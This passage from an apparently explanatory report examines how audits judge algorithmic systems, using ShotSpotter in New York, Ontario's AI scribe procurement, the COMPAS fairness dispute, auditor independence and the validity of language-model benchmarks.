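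In a written reply published with the New York City Comptroller's audit, the police objected that the comparison with 911 calls ignores the time a witness takes to call. They were right, but the vendor's review also takes time, an average of 43 seconds. Officers answering an alert arrived 4 minutes 33 seconds after the shot. Their advantage over a 911 call was therefore 55 seconds plus the caller's delay. For that advantage to reach five minutes, witnesses would have to wait about four minutes on average before calling.

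According to the audit, neither side could measure this delay. Measuring it might have been possible for the 89 shootings with both an alert and a call, because the sensors record when they detect the shot and the 911 system records when the call comes in. Using only those shootings would also answer another objection from SoundThinking, that the alerts and calls the auditors compared were not about the same incidents. The company adds that a seriously injured person can bleed to death in three to five minutes, so even 98 seconds could matter a great deal.

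### Who checked the vendor's 97 percent?

Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), two members of SoundThinking's board and its chief executive, answer the audit with a different figure in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*. They cite an independent review that put accuracy above 97 percent across all customers.

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023). The consultants compared the company's monthly scorecards with its underlying data and recalculated the results. For 2022, they found an accuracy of 97.63 percent over 270,367 alerts. Unlike New York's contract score, this figure counts false alarms, which were 0.36 percent of alerts.

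However, Edgeworth Economics took its error counts from problems customers had reported to the company. If officers find nothing and nobody files a report, the alert counts as correct. New York police classified 5 percent of June 2023's alerts as unfounded, about 14 times the rate in Edgeworth's review. Differences between cities and years could explain some of this gap, but under-reporting is an obvious possible cause.

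The consultants tested for under-reporting in two ways. They first removed the customers who reported the fewest problems, then instead kept them and assumed they had reported as often as the customer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percent each time. But the 10th percentile is near the bottom of the range, so the test would reveal little if most police departments rarely reported false alarms.

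Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) had already argued that customers' error reports can't replace rigorous testing. They cite Chicago, where police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts. Like New York's, those alerts were unconfirmed, so they don't establish a false alarm rate. The review verified the company's arithmetic but did not test whether alerts were correct when customers reported no error.

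### The police and the vendor reply

The police argued that the confirmed share was the wrong measure of the system. Officers may find no evidence of a real shooting because shooters leave, revolvers keep their casings, and most alerts come at night, when officers can't access private camera footage. In most cases detectives investigate later, and they may find evidence that is never added to the spreadsheet. The police also thought officers deter crime simply by turning up.

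The New York City Comptroller replied that the police could record later confirmations and had chosen not to. That is fair, but the auditors never really answered another objection from the police. The police wrote that they were open to a better standard but "have not received a recommended standard". The auditors had called for "more meaningful performance standards" and more published data, but had not proposed a formula or a pass mark.

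The auditors could have proposed that the police draw 200 unconfirmed alerts at random each year and check the detectives' files after three months. Independent experts would also listen to the recordings without knowing what the vendor had decided. If half the alerts turned out to be gunfire, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Test shots fired at times and places unknown to the vendor could measure how many gunshots the system misses. SoundThinking attached several recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it says even an untrained listener would recognise as gunshots. These recordings support the claim that some unconfirmed alerts are real, but they can't be used to estimate how many because the company selected them.

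The company also complained that it had no chance to comment on the report before publication, although the auditors had interviewed two of its staff. It accused the auditors of inventing a metric. They had used the police's categories, though the police didn't use those categories to judge the vendor.

SoundThinking is more persuasive when it says that the audit "measures the wrong thing" because it leaves out lives saved. It cites data from Pittsburgh, where the system was the only source of notice for 13 shooting victims over two years. Cities should want this kind of data, but New York's contract doesn't require it either, so the objection applies to the official score as much as to the auditors' alternative.

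Brad Lander, the comptroller, weakened the audit's case by overstating it. FOX 5 NY's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings* quotes him on publication day: "Chasing down car backfires and construction noise does not make us safer." But the auditors had found that only 5 percent of June's alerts were unfounded, and nobody knew whether another 82 percent were shootings.

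### What happened to the contract

The police accepted two of the five recommendations: to pay invoices on time, and to keep pressing the vendor wherever it missed the 90 percent target. The second was the only recommendation on performance that they accepted, and it enforced the measure the auditors had criticised. The police refused to make renewal depend on a fuller evaluation, saying this was not feasible before the contract expired in December 2024. The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained. The police neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations to improve the standards and publish the data, though ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts both as rejections.

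In February 2025 the New York City Comptroller's office refused to register the renewed contract. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that the draft lacked some legal approvals and added an optional fourth year, which violated the city's procurement rules. The audit played no part in the decision, because the office can reject a contract only on procedural grounds. In the announcement, Lander still called the unconfirmed alerts "false positives" and said the contract gave the company no incentive to correct them.

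SoundThinking replied that the police had asked for the extra year and that the contract did contain penalties. But those penalties are for missing the 90 percent target, and Lander had complained that there were none for false alarms.

Thirteen days after the refusal, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. In the announcement, the company repeats the 90 percent obligation, calls it an "accuracy rate", and gives an average of 94 percent for 2024, but mentions no standard for false alarms. NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026), a policy document updated in February, still credits the system with reducing response times.

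### Ontario's points for AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved a list of scribes that doctors and hospitals could buy starting in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario examined how the agency chose them, in the same May 2026 report that criticised the tests of the online identity service.

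Vendors first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Those that did went on to a second stage, where Supply Ontario scored them out of 530.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security, including risk assessments and outside audit reports | 93 | 55 |
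| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points, and no single criterion had a minimum. A product could therefore score zero on bias, system security and the accuracy of its notes and still earn up to 407 points. A vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario could reach 371 only by getting full marks on everything else.

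Vendors could earn more than twice as many points for signing the standard contract unchanged as for writing a correct note. The average approved vendor would have passed by 22 points even with an accuracy score of zero. A province may still have good reasons to favour local suppliers, and a few of the points for clinical format went to vendors that monitored and improved their accuracy.

### The test with two recordings

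For the accuracy score, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their software and sent back the notes, which medical professionals checked. The evaluators found at least one type of error in the notes from each of the 20 approved vendors.

| Error | Approved vendors affected |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
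| Invented information or suggested treatment that nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed some or all of those details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Some invented details could have affected a patient's care. One note included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Other notes added blood tests or a referral for therapy.

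These figures count vendors, not notes, so they don't mean that scribes get the drug wrong in 60 percent of consultations. All the vendors worked from the same two conversations, so one unclear drug name could have misled a dozen of them. Two notes per vendor are also far too few to rank the products. A scribe that makes a serious error in 20 percent of its notes has a 64 percent chance of making none in two notes, while one that does so in only 10 percent has a 19 percent chance of making at least one.

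The vendors produced their notes offline, with nobody watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario warned that they could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. If an AI scribe produces a clean note half the time, a vendor that ran it five times and sent the best version would have a clean note 97 percent of the time. There is no evidence that any vendor did this. Supply Ontario could have removed the doubt by requiring a live demonstration, but it didn't. It also asked vendors to describe their controls for bias but not to supply test results, so it couldn't tell whether a scribe worked for patients with different accents.

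### Supply Ontario's replies

Supply Ontario disagreed that accuracy, bias, security and privacy should carry more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together already gave them enough weight. But vendors met the mandatory requirements by declaring that they did. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no outside security report or certificate, and five had supplied no threat or privacy assessments.

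It did agree to set minimum scores in future procurements of AI systems, and this matters more than the weights. If accuracy had been worth 100 points instead of 20, with the pass mark still at 70 percent, the total would have been 610 points and the pass mark 427. A vendor with no points for accuracy could still have scored 510 and passed. A minimum score for accuracy would have excluded that vendor whatever the weights.

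Supply Ontario's other promises vary in strength. It will require bias test results from vendors and has added yearly security reports to its current scribe contracts. It will "consider" live demonstrations and study whether scribes can require doctors to confirm that they have read each note. The Auditor General of Ontario did not ask it to retest the accuracy of the 20 products already on the list.

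The audit's error counts are probably a poor guide to how the same products perform today, because vendors may have replaced their underlying models since they submitted those notes for the procurement. The list has the same weakness, since it rests on the same two recordings. The finding about the pass mark doesn't depend on the age of the software.

Another objection is that doctors check the notes. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors use digital tools, tells them to in its guidelines, but the software wasn't required to make them sign off. The procurement test scored unchecked drafts, so it can't show how many errors reach a patient's file. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 10 percent of notes and doctors catch 80 percent of these. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would still file a seriously wrong note every other day on average. Doctors probably also notice a wrong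 drug more easily than a missing remark about depression, because the wrong drug is on the page.

The test also did not compare the scribes' notes with notes doctors write themselves. Doctors make mistakes too, particularly when they write notes at the end of a long day, so a scribe that makes some errors might still be an improvement. The test also did not measure how much work the software saves. Canada Health Infoway (2026), which runs a national scribe programme, reports meaningful benefits for primary care clinicians after six months, and the C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity* (2026) also finds strong demand and measurable benefits. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, argue that the risks are significant enough for patients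 to refuse. Weighing these positions would require error rates from real consultations, measured after the doctor's review, and data on the time saved.

### Comparing the two audits

Both auditors made their strongest finding without measuring anything new. Anyone can work out from New York's formula that a false alarm raises the score, and from Ontario's score sheet that a product could pass with no points for accuracy. Neither auditee disputed the arithmetic. The arguments were about the auditors' figures for actual performance, which were much less certain.

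| | ShotSpotter | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor proved | The contract score rises with false alarms | A product could pass with no points for accuracy |
| What the auditor's evidence left out | Whether unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, and whether faster arrival saved lives | Error rates in real consultations, errors left after a doctor's review, and time saved |
| What the auditee accepted | Enforcing the existing 90 percent target | Minimum scores, but not higher weights |
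| What changed | The police renewed for three years, with the 90 percent target still in place | Yearly security reports now, and minimum scores promised for future purchases |

Ontario's auditor made more progress, at least on paper, probably partly because a minimum score is a specific change that an agency can easily make the next time it buys software. New York's auditors asked the police to design a better standard themselves, while the police were arguing that no good one was available. Timing probably mattered too. Supply Ontario could agree to new rules for future vendors without reconsidering the 20 it had already approved, whereas the police would have had to reconsider a system they were using every night.

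## Who decides when two definitions of quality conflict?

New York's formula was easy to fault because it gave a gunshot detector credit for false alarms. A dispute is harder to settle when each side has a defensible metric and no realistic model can satisfy both. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

### One risk score, two verdicts

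COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any medium or high score as a flag. The miss rate is the share of rearrested people whom the software did not flag.

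| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased because its error rates differed by race. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe compared precision instead and judged the software fair, since about 60 percent of flagged people in each group had a new arrest. It called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

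Both calculations are correct, but they use different denominators that are easy to confuse. In its published answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45 percent of Black "higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23 percent of white ones. Those figures are shares of the defendants who had no new arrest. Among defendants flagged as higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest, so the share is slightly higher for white defendants.

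Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that, according to the company's user guide, medium scores attract interest from supervision agencies. Counting only high scores made the disparity worse. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk.

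*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's dataset that raised the overall share of people with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake barely affected the false positive and miss rates, but it made COMPAS look better on precision, the metric that Northpointe preferred. With the same error rates and the corrected base rate, overall precision falls from 61 to about 52 percent.

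### Why both comparisons cannot come out equal

Suppose a tool scores *N* people, and a share *p* of them will have a new arrest. It correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the miss rate, and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If PPV is the precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Therefore:

$$(1-p)\times FPR = p\,(1-FNR)\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

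$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in two groups. Its false positive rate in each group is the odds of a new arrest, times the ratio of false to true positives (0.667), times the share of new arrests it predicts (0.6). If half of one group will have a new arrest, the false positive rate for that group must be 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 0.40. If 30 percent of the other group will, the rate must be 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 0.17. A programmer can't remove that gap while keeping precision and the miss rate equal across the groups.

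*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute and set out the available compromises. The table applies the identity to the Broward County counts and leaves the figures for white defendants unchanged.

| What the county makes equal | What must then differ |
|---|---|
| Precision and false positive rate | Miss rate: 68% for Black defendants, 48% for white |
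| Precision and miss rate | False positive rate: 38% for Black defendants, 23% for white |
| False positive rate and miss rate | Precision: 70% for Black defendants, 59% for white |

Making both precision and the false positive rate equal across racial groups would mean missing 68 percent of the Black defendants who are later arrested again, up from 28 percent. Chouldechova thinks it may be better in some cases to let precision differ, which a court could do by setting a different threshold for each group. But then two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

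Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They wanted the scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted people with the outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people without it. Call these averages *y* and *x*. In a calibrated group, the overall average score equals the base rate:

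$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Two groups with different base rates *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means perfect prediction. The other exception is equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting all the conditions even approximately requires being close to one of these exceptions, and that the result applies to human judges as well as software. For simple flags, a tool that never raises a false alarm is also an exception, because its precision is 100 percent in every group even if it misses people.

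These proofs treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on what they stand to gain or lose from the classification. Changing those stakes can shift the base rates until otherwise incompatible criteria can be met together. In one example, the change strengthens incentives to comply, but in another it discourages compliance. A court could hardly defend encouraging more people to offend in order to equalize its error rates, so changing the stakes still involves a choice about values.

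### What the use of the score can settle

An auditor can narrow the dispute by finding out what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose a flag adds 12 months to a sentence. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not be rearrested, the average difference in punishment between two groups equals the added penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve an average of about 2.6 months (12 × 0.214) longer than white defendants who would not be rearrested.

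If flagged defendants instead got a place in a good drug treatment programme, a false positive might do little harm. The miss rate would matter more, and white defendants would have the stronger complaint, because the software fails to flag 48 percent of the white defendants who are later rearrested. The housing office is in a similar position because its flags lead to an offer of help.

Knowing how a score is used doesn't completely settle which definition of quality should prevail. Broward County mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. A false positive could therefore keep someone in jail, which is a strong reason to examine false positive rates. But a judge also needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, if equal scores carry different risks in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

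An auditor should also question the use of arrests to measure reoffending. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, although courts care about crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If 60 percent of both Black and white defendants reoffended, but police caught 86 percent of the Black reoffenders and 65 percent of the white ones, the recorded base rates would be about 52 and 39 percent, close to those in Broward County. There is no evidence that policing explains the whole difference, but an auditor who ignored the possibility could spend months choosing between two metrics that use the same faulty label.

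### Should the auditor defer?

One view is that auditors should accept any reasonable definition. The best argument for this view is that the auditee has to answer for the decision, and every available definition fails some sensible test. An auditor who rejected COMPAS for its unequal error rates might have to reject its replacement for unequal precision.

Deference also makes audits more consistent. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. Inspectors who could also write their own codes would presumably have disagreed even more.

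The main objection is that an auditee can choose a measure because its system will pass. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can leave possible discrimination undetected. Suppose a lender refuses 2 percent of applicants in one group and 6 percent in another. Applicants in the second group are three times as likely to be refused, but the gap is only 4 percentage points, and the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold.

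The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes what can happen when outside reviewers test a company only against its own goals. The FTC often requires privacy assessments of this kind when it settles a case. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. An auditor who intends to defer to the developer's definition should at least ask which other metrics the team considered and how the model scored on them.

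### Should the auditor substitute a better metric?

An auditor who thinks the chosen metric is wrong could argue for another from first principles. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) shows how, using a lending model. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities should be judged by their effect on the worst off. Simulation studies suggest that the most harmful error for applicants is a loan they cannot repay, so a lender that accepts Rawls's view should look at how those loans are distributed. This argument gives the auditor a reason for the metric that others can examine.

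But people who disagree about the metric may also disagree about Rawls. The paper accepts that someone has to defend the chosen view of fairness, and that a different view may lead to a different metric. In the COMPAS case, the worst-off person might be a defendant wrongly held in jail or the victim of a crime committed by someone the court released, and an auditor has no special authority to decide which.

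The same problem arises when weighing one kind of error against another. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm. Under the net benefit formula, a ratio of 2.6 means flagging anyone whose risk is above 28 percent, and a ratio of 15 lowers that threshold to about 6 percent. An auditor who picked one of these ratios would in effect be setting the county's detention policy.

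An auditor can much more easily justify replacing a metric when the existing one defeats the auditee's own purpose. At the housing office, for example, the auditor only has to show that the current metric fails to measure what the office already wants, and does not have to decide whose interests matter more.

### Should the auditor hand the choice back?

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to show how a system's objective was chosen, but not choose it themselves. An audit should identify who defined the problem, which alternatives they considered, who bears the consequences of errors and who can contest a decision. Auditors should not replace legislators, courts or affected communities. But the objective is already a policy choice, and treating it as a technical specification protects it from scrutiny.

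When both metrics are defensible, the most persuasive position is that elected officials should choose between them. The auditor of a tool like COMPAS could give the county's officials a table of the tradeoffs and explain, for example, that equal error rates would mean unequal precision. The officials would then have to choose publicly and give a reason.

In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan offer a practical way to prepare for a choice between conflicting definitions of quality. The auditor first scores the system on each metric, ideally without considering whose interests are at stake, and then uses a matrix to record how much each metric matters to each interest. If the system makes decisions automatically at some threshold, the auditor also asks how the team found and justified that threshold. Scoring the system before judging each metric's importance makes it harder to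 drop a metric after a bad result.

The people affected may also want something that neither side has offered. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants wrote 47 fairness criteria. Only 15 were existing metrics used directly, and 18 were new criteria about process rather than outcome. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose outcome metrics for a credit model, and only six used the same metric or combination for every characteristic they examined. An auditor who asked the participants in these studies to choose between ProPublica's metric and Northpointe's might have missed most of what they cared about.

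These groups are too small to represent the public, and consulting more people would not produce agreement. COMPAS affects defendants, crime victims and their families, sometimes within the same household. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each view.

The more serious objection is that nobody may act on the referral, as happened when New York's auditors left the police to improve the ShotSpotter standard. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, published in ICLR Blogposts, criticizes the continued use of COMPAS in courts while researchers argued about its metrics. An auditor can reduce this risk by naming the body that should decide, setting a date for its answer and publishing the results under both metrics in the meantime. If the body then makes a lawful choice and explains it, the auditor can reasonably defer to it in later audits.

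### What weakens an auditor's judgement

All of this assumes that the auditor is free to report an unwelcome result, but the auditee often chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on the effect of this arrangement comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Half the plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to recheck some of their readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also linked these auditors' pay to accuracy.

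Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the pollution limit. The reforms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that reporting improved because of the incentives rather than the honesty of particular auditors.

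Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method alone. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. AI audits may be more vulnerable in one respect. An auditor in Gujarat had to misreport a reading to please a plant, because the pollution limits were fixed, whereas an AI auditor who can choose the metric may be able to please the client without misreporting anything. *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that auditors do choose metrics their clients will pass, but offers no data on how often.

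Long relationships can also make auditors more lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were easier on sites they had inspected before. They also report that financial auditors tend to do worse audits when a client seems willing to buy other services from them later. Changing auditors regularly might help, but the evidence is mixed, because a new auditor has to learn how the organisation works.

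In a dispute about fit, an auditor who doesn't know how courts use a medium COMPAS score can't judge whether to count it as a flag. Training also helps. Raji and colleagues cite research in which better-trained supply-chain audit teams found significantly more violations. A court could pair an outside statistician with someone who knows pretrial work but has no stake in the contract.

Limited access can prevent even a knowledgeable auditor from judging a metric. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for only one of its assessments. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit included no independent test of the company's data or models, and anyone had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the results. Without such tests, an auditor cannot tell whether another metric would have changed the verdict.

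The COMPAS case suggests that an auditor challenging a metric usually needs scores and outcomes for individual cases more than the source code. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe described the basics of its formula but withheld the detailed calculations as proprietary. ProPublica could still calculate every rate in the dispute because it obtained the scores under Florida's public records law and could look up later arrests. However, it had to match people by name and date of birth, and it found errors in 3.75 percent of a sample of 400 cases. An official auditor with access to court identifiers could have avoided many of those errors.

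### The case for paid audits

Defenders of paid audits can point out that paid auditors are not always timid. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The German Marshall Fund credits the auditors with real independence, but notes that Facebook made no firm commitment to follow their advice. Facebook's chief operating officer said the company would not make every change they called for.

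Contracts can also protect an auditor. In the pymetrics audit, advance payment removed the fear of losing the fee. But it gave the auditor no right to ask whether the four-fifths rule was the right test, and Raji and colleagues still object that pymetrics helped frame the questions.

A practical argument for private auditors is that governments can't inspect every system. Raji and colleagues accept this, and recommend accrediting auditors and having a regulator or central fund choose or pay them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional audit firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital are already shaping the field, so such rules may be harder to introduce later.

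The Gujarat experiment supports the same compromise. Auditors under the new system were still private, for-profit firms, but the plants could no longer choose or dismiss them. 3ie, which publishes evaluations of development programmes, reports that the state's pollution regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent. An AI regulator could adopt a similar arrangement and also require auditors to register their metrics before seeing any results.

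## How is quality judged when a general-purpose model has no single use?

An auditor can register a metric in advance only if someone knows what the model is for. The housing office's developers knew that caseworkers would phone the households their model flagged. A company that releases a large language model, which writes text in reply to whatever a user types, doesn't know whether customers will use it to draft contracts, tutor children or answer medical questions. So it publishes scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Customers then choose a use and often take the scores as evidence that the model is good enough for it.

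Suppose a software company builds a letter assistant on a general-purpose model and offers it to the housing office. A tenant photographs a letter from the landlord, and the assistant explains what it means and gives the deadline for replying. The model's developer has published a score of 97 percent on a benchmark for reading text in photographs, but nobody there has seen the letters that landlords send in this city. The housing office's staff have not seen the benchmark's questions.

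### The claim about the model and the claim about the product

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates four things that buyers tend to treat as one: the model's answers on a benchmark, the output of an application built on the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences of using that work. Sound evidence about two of them doesn't necessarily support a conclusion about the whole. In one invented example, one study finds that a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials, and another finds that lawyers catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations in an application's drafts. Neither study checks for cases the application's search failed to find. If the search misses a controlling case in 20 percent of requests, a fifth of the finished memos are still defective.

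The calculation can be wrong even when two studies measure the same thing. Suppose lawyers catch 98 percent of invented citations but only half of omitted cases. System A makes 20 errors per 100 memos, all invented citations, and system B makes 5, all omissions. After review, system A has 0.4 errors left and system B has 2.5, so system B's finished memos contain more errors even though its drafts contained fewer. Across both systems, the lawyers caught about 88 percent of errors. Anyone who applied that average to system B would expect 0.6 errors to remain, about a quarter of the actual 2.5.

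Reynolds describes legal-research companies that made this kind of leap. They advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the software retrieved its sources from trusted databases, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries.

Two products built on the same model can also behave differently. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical tools. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model first ask about the patient's medications and allergies. No test of the model alone could reveal this difference.

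Reynolds divides the work of justification according to who can observe what. For the letter assistant, there are three parties.

| Claim | Who should justify it | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads printed text in photographs | The model's developer | Benchmark results, with the exact version, settings and individual answers |
| The assistant finds the right date in landlords' letters | The software company | A test on a sample of real letters |
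| Tenants come away knowing the date | The housing office, with the company's help | A test with tenants |
| Fewer tenants miss their deadline | The housing office | A comparison with tenants who did not use the assistant |

This division doesn't excuse a developer that advertises its model for housing advice, because developers are responsible for the uses they promote. No one should make the last claim if tenants can't be observed meeting or missing their deadlines.

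The office would also learn more from the developer's score if it could see the answers behind it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question, answer and mark whenever the law and ethics allow. Its repository holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 questions. The office could then recalculate the score using only the questions that look like letters. The main objection is that published questions can end up in the training data of later models, so some developers may reasonably prefer to give auditors private access.

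### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

The evidence for a claim about the model often has gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks from six leading AI conferences. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189, and a language model followed by human reviewers reduced these to 445. Then 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from and how it scored the answers.

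About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but experts dispute almost half of those definitions, including that of "harmlessness." Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. This matters to a buyer because realistic tasks include requirements that are easy to leave out of a test. For instance, automated tests can show that code runs correctly, but the people who maintain the software also need to be able to understand and change it.

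About 38 percent of the benchmarks took questions from human exams or other existing sources. Mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on them doesn't predict how a model will perform on harder numbers. The letter assistant could have the same problem if its benchmark uses clean scans but tenants send photographs of crumpled paper.

Only 16 percent of the articles used error margins or statistical tests to compare models. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 97 percent has an error margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the office shouldn't pay extra for a model that scores only half a point higher than another.

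These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52), about as much as the two auditors of the sepsis model. The review recorded what the articles reported, and a benchmark with a poor write-up may still be a good test. It left out benchmarks that AI companies release without a conference paper, including many of those in product announcements.

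### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined scores instead of write-ups. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of abilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety properties such as bias. They then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Under their test, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and that order should be less like the ranking from a benchmark of something else.

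The ability benchmarks passed the first half of the test but mostly failed the second, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. The safety benchmarks often failed the first half. Several that shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal" ranked the models in almost unrelated orders, and some pairs tended to rank them in opposite orders.

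The clearest individual case is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy rankings resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve a model's BBQ score by improving its reading comprehension, without changing how it treats women.

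The finding about reasoning and knowledge is less certain. The models ranged from very small to very large, and large models tend to do better at everything, which would make any two ability rankings look alike. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this. Safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because "safety" covers several unrelated properties. Some benchmarks did match their names. Results on a benchmark of over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, resembled those on other over-refusal benchmarks and differed from those on every ability benchmark. An auditor may learn more about a benchmark by reading twenty of its questions than by relying on its name.

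### One set of answers, several scores

Even a benchmark with a suitable name and good questions can produce very different scores, depending on what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

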